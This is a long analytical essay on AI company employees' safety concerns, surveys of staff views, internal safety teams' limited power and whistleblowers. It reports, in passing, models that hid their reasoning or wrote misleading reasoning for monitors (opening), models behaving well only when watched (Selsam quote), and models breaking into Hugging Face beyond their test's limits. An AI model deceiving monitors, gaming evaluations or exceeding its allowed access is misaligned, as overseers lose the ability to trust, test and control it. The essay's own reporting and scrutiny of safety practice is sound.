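The harshest criticism of executives comes from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. In tests, these models had proved difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

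Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Both replies describe precautions but don't answer the complaint that executives fail to grasp the danger, which would be hard to rebut in a press statement.

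Anonymity lets people describe unreleased models and criticise their bosses without losing their jobs, so anonymous reports can contain facts that no open letter would. Two dozen people are also unlikely to have invented the same worry. But their number doesn't show how common that worry is. Even if every source worked at OpenAI, they would make up about a quarter of one percent of a workforce of 10,000, and Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. People who think their company is behaving well have less reason to call a reporter. Readers also can't tell whether a source attended the meetings where executives weighed safety against revenue or heard about them from a colleague.

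An employee's fear about what executives will choose is a prediction. It may be based on long experience of how those executives behave, but it is weaker evidence than an account of a specific time they overruled a safety concern.

Some employees have voiced their concerns under their own names. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that people were losing the ability to test them. A model that knows when it is being watched can behave well for the test, so models would "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work (making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Fortune described his estimate of the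 probability as close to 10%.

Warnings from named employees are easier to assess because readers can see what the speaker works on and judge the argument. They also suggest that some leaders share their staff's concerns. When Hubinger posted that development was becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe, he was quoting Amodei. Anthropic's employees and chief executive seem to disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether the company will act on it. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Amodei wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", but some of his staff evidently doubt this.

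### The missing surveys

No published survey appears to measure what share of employees at any frontier AI company worry about its systems or trust its executives to handle them. A survey of a random sample of staff could show how common these views are.

AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, and Coventry University have been running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, how their companies evaluate those concerns and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but no comparison of companies, and respondents need not name their employer. Participation is voluntary, so people with a concern to report may be more likely to take part.

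Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at a frontier AI company and four had previously worked at one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research, the subject of "Pacing the Frontier", as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than frontier company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

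Because the response rate was low, the share of those invited who hold this worry could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 people who did not take part share it, to 97%, if all of them do. Field and colleagues also found the 182 invitees by looking for people who had published on self-improving AI and asking some participants to recommend others, so the group was not a cross-section of the industry.

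Larger surveys of experts include few company employees or do not separate them from other respondents. Only nine of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had 272 participants, said they worked at a frontier AI company. GovAI's *New Survey* had a response rate of 55.4%, but its 51 respondents included academics and people from civil society as well as AI company staff, and GovAI had selected them as leading experts on safety and governance.

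*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) reports survey answers by employer, though about working conditions rather than AI risks. It had 67 respondents from Google DeepMind, 42 from the rest of Google and 30 from Apple. Too few people responded from other companies to report their answers separately without endangering respondents' anonymity, and any survey of a small company's staff would have the same problem.

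Surveys of AI researchers in general give a rough idea of what people in the field believe, though the results depend heavily on the question. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, Fortune reported. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But when another survey asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The proportion was about the same in industry as in universities. Many more of the 3,718 answers were about how people use AI outside the laboratory.

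These results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more day to day about fraud or surveillance. But the results suggest that a letter about runaway AI covers only part of what concerns people in the industry.

### Weapons, surveillance, jobs and electricity

Employees objected to existing uses of AI before most of them were discussing human extinction. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025, it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios.

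In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. Engadget counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

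The Google figure is about double the 191 Google employees on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier". The comparison is rough because the counts come from different stages of the two campaigns, but a specific military use seems to have prompted at least as many Google employees to act as the prospect of AI that improves itself.

Employees at Amazon, which runs data centres for AI companies and builds its own models, complain mainly about jobs and the environment. In November 2026, more than 1,000 of them were campaigning to slow the expansion of its AI data centres, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning* (Faisal, 2026). They said the expansion strained power and water supplies and that Amazon was neglecting its climate goals. They also feared being replaced by the systems they were building, as their chief executive,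 Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would shrink the workforce. In June, three of the company's software engineers had testified before Seattle's city council.

These campaigns ask an employer to give something up, such as a military customer or a building plan. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the government to develop something, and two of the main employers approve. An Amazon engineer who testifies publicly against the company's expansion therefore takes a greater risk than an Anthropic engineer who signs below Amodei's name. The testimony is better evidence of conviction, but Amazon's executives deserve no credit for that conviction.

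### Who speaks and who stays silent

Several biases affect what outsiders hear, and they don't all push in the same direction. People who fear AI are more likely to look for work on a safety team, and safety staff are prominent among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". They include Hubinger; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; and Anca Dragan, Google's vice president for AI safety. Their alarm could come from what they see at work or from beliefs they already held. The concern isn't confined to specialists, since a recruiter, an account executive, a labour economist and many ordinary software engineers also signed. But many signatories gave no job title, so nobody can work out what share are safety staff.

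Whole companies select people in the same way. Wright recalls that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after concluding that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Anthropic has since presented itself as the responsible developer, so it probably attracts applicants who worry about AI's risks. It may have more signatories than OpenAI because of who chooses to work there, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how dangerous either company's conduct is.

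If the most worried employees resign, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Former employees are freer to talk, so the press may hear a good deal from them, but a survey of current employees would miss them.

Employees of these companies have a financial reason to stay silent, because they often hold shares or options. According to AIWI, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company). An employee's warning that a model is too dangerous to release is more credible when releasing it would raise the value of their own shares.

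Some employees risk more than others by speaking out. Top researchers are so scarce that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Their employers can't easily replace them and mostly let them say what they like online. A junior engineer or a recruiter has much less protection, and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees in the autumn may have made even specialists more careful. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" (267) withheld their names from the public list. They thought there was some disadvantage in publicly supporting a statement that their own chief executive might have endorsed.

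Signing can also be fashionable, and once a founder and most of a team have signed, an employee may find it more awkward to refuse than to sign. So a signature is better evidence of belief when the letter is risky and few people have signed it than when the letter is popular and hundreds already have.

### Why people sign

People who sign an open letter do not necessarily agree with all of it. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the March 2023 "pause letter" why they had signed. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. They acknowledge that the sample was very small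 and left out everyone who had declined to sign.

Almost none of the participants had much hope that the pause would happen, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The participants signed anyway because they wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, or because a public letter might give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power.

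Those signatories were mostly outsiders, and employees of AI companies may have other motives. But at least one signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" gave a similar tactical reason. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. People at rival companies who privately want a way to slow AI development can act together more easily once each knows that the others want it too. Someone could sign for that reason while being unsure how likely a disaster is, so the 1,324 signatories may range from Gao, who thinks survival depends on slowing down, to colleagues who only want the option to exist.

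## Internal safety teams and their power over products

Employees who worry about a product can do little unless the company gives someone the power to change or stop it. Most large AI developers and platform companies employ people to prevent harm, but these people do several kinds of work and have very different amounts of power.

### What the teams do

Safety teams at frontier AI companies work mainly on the model. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and look for signs that it deceives the people who run it.

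Responsible AI (RAI) teams also deal with fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Their members might test whether a recruitment tool scores women below equally qualified men, or record where a model's training data came from. Many work at companies that don't train frontier models, such as banks and makers of medical software.

Trust and safety teams deal with what people do on a service. They write rules against harassment and fraud, remove posts that break the rules, and follow up on users' complaints. Platform companies had such teams long before they had chatbots.

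Staff on any of these teams can affect a product at four stages.

| Stage | What safety staff can do | What usually limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Question whether to build a feature, or change the data and goals behind it | Product teams often consult them after settling the main features |
| Testing | Look for dangerous abilities, bias and leaks of private data | The launch date determines how long they have |
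| Release | Advise executives to launch, wait or add safeguards | Executives can overrule the advice |
| Monitoring | Track misuse and complaints, then tighten safeguards or press for withdrawal | Some users have already suffered the harm, and withdrawal costs revenue |

Safety teams achieve the most with the least effort when they object at the design stage, because changing a plan takes less work than rebuilding a finished product. The release decision is the clearest test of their power, because by then the company can easily see what it would lose by being cautious.

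A company can also rely mostly on monitoring, releasing a product and fixing problems as they appear. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, criticised the practice when he resigned in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing larger as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

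Iterative deployment is useful because testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try. But it works much better for small, reversible harms than for large ones.

### What 161 studies found

Most research on these teams concerns RAI staff. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases for more, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They read every paper themselves, without generative AI, and sorted the findings into themes.

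The field is young, and about two-thirds of the papers Deng and colleagues found came out after 2022. They found two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants, while only two papers used controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly practitioners' accounts of their own work, which help show how companies treat safety staff but can't measure how often those staff get their way.

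Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI products and has its own responsible AI programme. All nine have written papers that qualified for the review. An industry employer might prefer to hear about progress, so the review's criticisms of companies are a little more persuasive than its reports of progress.

In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed that their work raised no such issues. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. In one study, organisations had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

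Later studies describe a more organised effort. Companies have created specialised jobs for RAI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some developers say that fairness testing has become "habitual", and some employers count good model documentation towards staff performance targets. Before 2022, few practitioners knew the free software researchers had written to measure bias, but many now use it and adapt it to their own products. Companies have also turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits, and set up committees to oversee them.

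Some of this apparent progress could come from researchers talking to different people. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work.

More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the training to do it well. In one study, participants tried to stop a model from discriminating by sex by deleting the sex column from the data. This often fails because a model can infer a person's sex from other details, such as their occupation. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. A company that reported such tests in good faith could still mislead the public.

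Practitioners' priorities also differ from the public's. Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans and found that the public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy, while practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of performance. A team can therefore do what its members consider responsible and still disappoint the people it is meant to protect.

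### Less important than the product

The central finding of Deng and colleagues is about priorities. More than 120 of the papers, or about three-quarters, reported that companies often rank RAI work below other AI development. (This is a separate count from the 120 or so papers on poor training.)

Many studies describe responsible AI (RAI) teams as severely understaffed, with a particular shortage of designers and policy specialists. Managers assign software engineers to building models first, which leaves few to test for fairness or explain a model's decisions. The remaining staff take on work beyond their formal roles, which researchers repeatedly link to burnout. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report some improvement, but the gap between RAI and ordinary development remains large.

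RAI staff also lack time for the deeper analysis they would like to do. They usually have to work within a schedule and budget set by the people building the product, so they check only for obvious bias. Many papers report that leaders push back when RAI work would cost money or delay a launch, which is when it is easiest to tell whether a company's commitment is real.

Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. A team under pressure can fill in a form about a model's risks without changing the model, and the company then has a document to show customers. Some practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with better resources.

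The count of 120 papers can't show what share of companies behave this way, because it includes papers in which the problem came up in only one interview. People in most departments will also say they need more staff. But researchers heard the same complaints from 2019 to 2025, in different industries and from people in many roles. Resistance to launch delays is also a more specific complaint than wanting a bigger budget.

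Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Most commonly, organisations acted only when bad publicity or a regulator pushed them. It was often unclear who was in charge of responsible AI, and people did the work on top of their ordinary jobs. Interviewees wanted responsible AI to be part of every stage of product development and to count when managers judged performance.

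For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. They found a gap between policy and practice, and their interviewees described three obstacles to their work.

- The company organised its work around product launches, so anything that slowed a launch was unwelcome.
- Managers rewarded what they could measure. A new feature raises the number of users, while a harm that never happens leaves no figure to report.
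- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, and they had to find out again who made the decisions.

All of these obstacles can arise without any executive disliking ethics, so the study supports the constraint view. But executives decide what to measure and how often to reorganise. If they leave the same obstacles in place for years after staff have pointed them out, indifference becomes a more likely explanation.

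### Regulation as an argument inside the company

Responsible AI (RAI) staff need arguments that persuade managers who don't share their concerns. Deng and colleagues describe several, including protecting the company's reputation, meeting customers' demands and reducing the time RAI work takes. Many practitioners appeal to long-term profit, but several studies warn that a company persuaded this way may adopt only the ethical practices that are profitable and treat the rest as branding.

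Legal requirements are a stronger argument because they change what managers have to do. Practitioners tell managers that without responsible AI work, the company may be unable to sell its product in a regulated market. This argument works especially well in companies whose legal departments are already used to dealing with regulators. It can work even before a law takes effect, because the prospect of scrutiny leads companies to write policies, create jobs and set aside money.

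The pattern of concern inside companies suggests that law has this effect. Practitioners in Europe are consistently more aware of RAI than those elsewhere, and often say they learned about it through the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Privacy, which has the longest history of regulation, came first in each of four surveys that asked practitioners to rank RAI concerns. Cultural attitudes could explain part of the difference between countries, but they don't easily explain why privacy comes ahead of fairness within the same company.

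A badly designed law can produce more box-ticking. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to laws against discrimination by setting up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts came to accept these as evidence of good conduct even where treatment of workers had not changed. To avoid this, Deng and colleagues recommend that laws require a company to explain its trade-offs and show what it did about each risk it found.

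These findings apply only partly to frontier AI companies. The review covers papers up to August 2025, and most of them concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because nobody knows how far the results apply there. Start-ups had even more trouble supporting RAI work than large companies did. Frontier AI companies have larger safety teams than a typical start-up, but many of them also move fast and depend on investors.

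### OpenAI's changing teams

OpenAI's safety teams have the best-documented history of any at a frontier AI company, partly because so many members have left and talked about it. In July 2023, the company announced Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

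The promise was unusual because someone with access to the company's records could check it. It was also less generous than it sounds, since it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would buy later. If a hypothetical company has 100 units of computing power and promises 20, it is giving up a fifth, but if it later grows to 1,000 units, those 20 are only 2%.

Leike resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that the company's safety culture had suffered. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied anything close to the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly refused requests for more chips.

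If those sources are right, this is strong evidence against the executives. They chose the figure themselves seven months after ChatGPT launched, when they had already seen how much computing power customers would want. Competition may explain why they wanted the chips for products, but they knew about the competition when they made the promise.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after Leike left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had left by August 2024. Not everyone would count this as a loss, since Fortune also described critics who think AGI is decades away.

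OpenAI's AGI Readiness policy team, led by Miles Brundage, advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He treated whether the companies were on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

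A month earlier, OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The company disbanded the team in early 2026 and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. With seven people and a promotional role, Mission Alignment could hardly replace Superalignment, a research programme that was supposed to have a fifth of the company's chips, though Gizmodo described it as Superalignment's apparent successor.

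In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his role, at first temporarily. The safety teams now reported to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader.

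The most recent dispute concerns Preparedness, the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added a denial from a company spokesperson, who said that OpenAI had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

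In both accounts, senior staff now handle the risks subject by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks together any more. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. The Hugging Face breach shows why this matters, since it involved both skill at hacking and a model that ignored the limits of its test. Specialists who study only one of those problems could underrate the danger of the two combined.

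### What the departures show

The reorganisations coincided with many departures. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the internal committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, left in July 2026. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). After three and a half years at the company, Robinson described himself as one of its longest-serving employees.

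An argument published in Lawfare treats such departures as a warning. Someone who believes AI could be catastrophic and works on safety at a leading developer is among the people in the world best placed to reduce the danger. On this view, if that person quits, the company must have abandoned its support for safety work.

The conclusion is too strong, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI can continue the work elsewhere, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks. People also leave because they are tired or already rich, or because another employer made a better offer. But Leike's move is still some evidence of how he compared the two companies, since he could have done similar research at either.

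It would help to know whether safety staff leave more often than their colleagues. OpenAI also lost senior business executives in the summer of 2026, including Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, CTech reported. If everyone is leaving at the same rate, the exits are better evidence of what working at a fast-growing company is like than of its attitude to safety. Losing safety leaders can still do harm, because each new one has to learn which problems the last one had already found.

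A New Yorker investigation from April 2026 alleged that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public, according to Tech Brew. The investigation used memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Both men later founded rival companies, so neither is a neutral witness, but notes made at the time are harder to dismiss than recollections from years later.

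### Inside the research department or outside it

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger as a way to give safety staff more influence. He said safety work should be part of developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

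Research on RAI supports part of his case. Deng and colleagues found that safety work lasts longer when it is part of developers' existing routines, such as product reviews and model tests. A separate process is easier to skip when time is short. They also describe leaving RAI work until just before launch, or later, as a common failure. A separate team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished may find a serious fault too late to correct it. Much safety research also requires changing how a model is trained, which only the training team can do.

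The case for independent safety teams is about who settles disagreements. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint's commentary on the merger, safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen is also responsible for producing better models. If a safety researcher wants to delay a model, a manager with a deadline to meet can settle the disagreement, and the chief executive and board may never hear of it.

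Chen's own memo gave a reason to worry about this, because it said that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. If a team that used to test two models a year now has to test six, each model gets a third of the attention unless the team triples in size or automates much of the work. Research managers are best placed to see this problem, but they also set the pace.

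Companies can combine the two arrangements by putting safety researchers inside the teams that train models and giving the power to stop a release to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. Deng and colleagues recommend both closer integration and explicit authority, with a clear way to escalate concerns.

OpenAI's formal safety structure includes a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risks of new models, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which can delay a launch. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, addressed their protest to both. Similar bodies at other companies have often been weak. According to Deng and colleagues, review boards for AI are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or money.

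The merger could turn out well if the board's committee is willing to overrule the research department. Without that check, integration lets safety staff see more of how decisions are made but doesn't let them make those decisions. Gizmodo, which somewhat sarcastically listed the OpenAI teams that no longer exist, conceded that there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

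### Teams at other companies

X, formerly Twitter, made the clearest cuts to its safety teams. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, the company dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team. Over the following seven months, it cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849, and its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55, according to figures later obtained by Australia's online safety regulator.

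Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of that team to generative AI products. Meta has said for years that about 40,000 people work on safety and security, a figure that includes outside contractors who review posts. The figure is evidence of real spending on moderation, but not of whether anyone can stop a new AI feature.

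The size of a company's safety staff depends on whom it counts, as Microsoft's record shows. In March 2023, Microsoft closed an ethics and society team that had shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Two months later, it said that nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The closure and the count are compatible because Microsoft had kept a central office to write its rules and spread other responsible AI staff across the company. However, the closed team had helped product designers apply those rules, which is harder to do from a central office.

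Google said in 2021 that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. In 2024, safety researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their team had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. Growth rates can't show whether a safety team is growing faster than the rest of a company that is also growing quickly.

Anthropic has not published a comparable series of headcounts. A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its safety framework, and in October 2024 the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. So the company that advertises its caution most also gave one person senior roles in both research and safety. Kaplan's signature on "Pacing the Frontier" suggests he takes the danger seriously, but anyone who holds both jobs has to decide whether to delay his own work.

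### Measuring a team's power

The record so far best fits the constraint view. RAI staff at ordinary companies have gained titles, tools and formal procedures, but they still tend to lose when their work threatens a launch. Companies have also paid for thousands of safety jobs and much useful research, and the sincerity view explains this effort better than it explains how much power safety teams have. The self-interest view explains X's cuts well and is a serious rival explanation for OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment. Frontier AI companies have held back models over safety concerns, but outsiders rarely learn whether a safety team forced the decision or executives had already made it.

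Companies could settle much of this by publishing the number of full-time safety staff each year beside the total number of technical staff, using the same definition every time. They could also report the share of computing power that goes to safety research, counting separately any research that mainly makes products more useful. A share of current computing power would be more informative than a fixed amount like the one OpenAI promised in 2023.

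The number of launches a safety team stopped would also be valuable, but it can mislead without the number of objections. Suppose two companies each launch 20 products and each delay two of them on safety grounds. At one, safety staff objected only to those two products. At the other, they objected to ten and were overruled on eight. The number of delays is the same, even though the second team is usually overruled. A team might also stop nothing because developers fixed every problem it raised at the design stage, so the figures should include products that changed before release.

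Companies could give these numbers to an auditor without revealing how their models work. The auditor would also need to speak to the safety staff privately, because a team that expects to be overruled may stop objecting, and the record would then make it look as if the team agreed.

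## What happens to employees who object

Safety staff who lose an argument about a launch can drop the matter, keep objecting or quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation that is getting worse "exit", and complaining to try to change it "voice". He argued that loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, leads members to put off leaving and complain first.

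Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its likeliest critics. OpenAI had this problem in 2024, when about half of its staff working on long-term risks left. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Fifteen people can bargain with a chief executive if they threaten to leave together, but mostly can't if they leave one at a time.

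Resigning also doesn't make a researcher who fears that AI might kill everyone any safer. Many such researchers therefore stay, hoping to prevent something worse. Hirschman thought a similar hope kept American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from resigning. He also described how the White House weakened internal opposition by giving doubters a recognised role as dissenters, which eased their consciences and made their objections easy to discount. A safety team is in much the same position if it can always object but never changes a decision.

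| Choice | What it can achieve | What it may cost the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Argue inside the company | The product changes before it hurts anyone | Goodwill and promotion, if managers tire of the argument |
| Refuse to do the work | The company loses time finding a replacement | The job |
| Resign | Leaders lose a skilled employee, and outsiders may ask why | Salary, shares not yet earned, and influence from within |
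| Tell a regulator | An official can demand documents | Legal fees and a long wait, with some protection in law |
| Tell reporters or the public | Voters and legislators hear about the danger | The job, future offers of work, and perhaps a lawsuit over confidential information |

### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute about a research paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she said it had fired her.

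Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper had ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021, Google also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of copying confidential documents out of its systems.

Gebru's ultimatum gave Google some grounds for parting with her. But her paper drew mainly on published research, so protecting trade secrets doesn't explain why managers wanted it withdrawn. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes her case as part of a recurring cycle. A company sets up a team of idealists, commercial pressure reduces the team's funding, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation.

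In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements that also barred them from mentioning the agreements. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about this threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would release them from the agreements and would not take their shares.

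Altman may have signed without reading closely, but someone senior approved a threat against people's savings, and the company withdrew it only after a reporter found out. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would have protected OpenAI's secrets, so the non-disparagement agreement added protection only against criticism. It applied to the people who knew most about the company's safety work.

OpenAI had also dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that April over an alleged leak. The details come from Aschenbrenner, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for AGI before sharing it with three outside researchers. He also said the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

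In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn". Six of them withheld their names. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

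The last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because it lets an employee decide when the other routes have failed and which secrets the public needs to know. The signatories asked because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

Some employees leave so they can speak. Brundage resigned later that year partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Other former OpenAI employees joined independent experts in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to become a for-profit business, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. In October 2025, the two officials let a revised plan go ahead, with conditions about safety and the non-profit's control. These former employees got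 further than most objectors, probably because they went to officials who already had legal power over the decision.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he said that its safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems. The press usually calls him a whistleblower, but he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or a promise. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call its safety work fake either. In an interview with Mills (2026) for *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut ..."

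Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and its employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, so if his warning affected his wealth at all, it probably reduced it. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but his forecast could still be wrong, and he had seen Anthropic from the inside only briefly.

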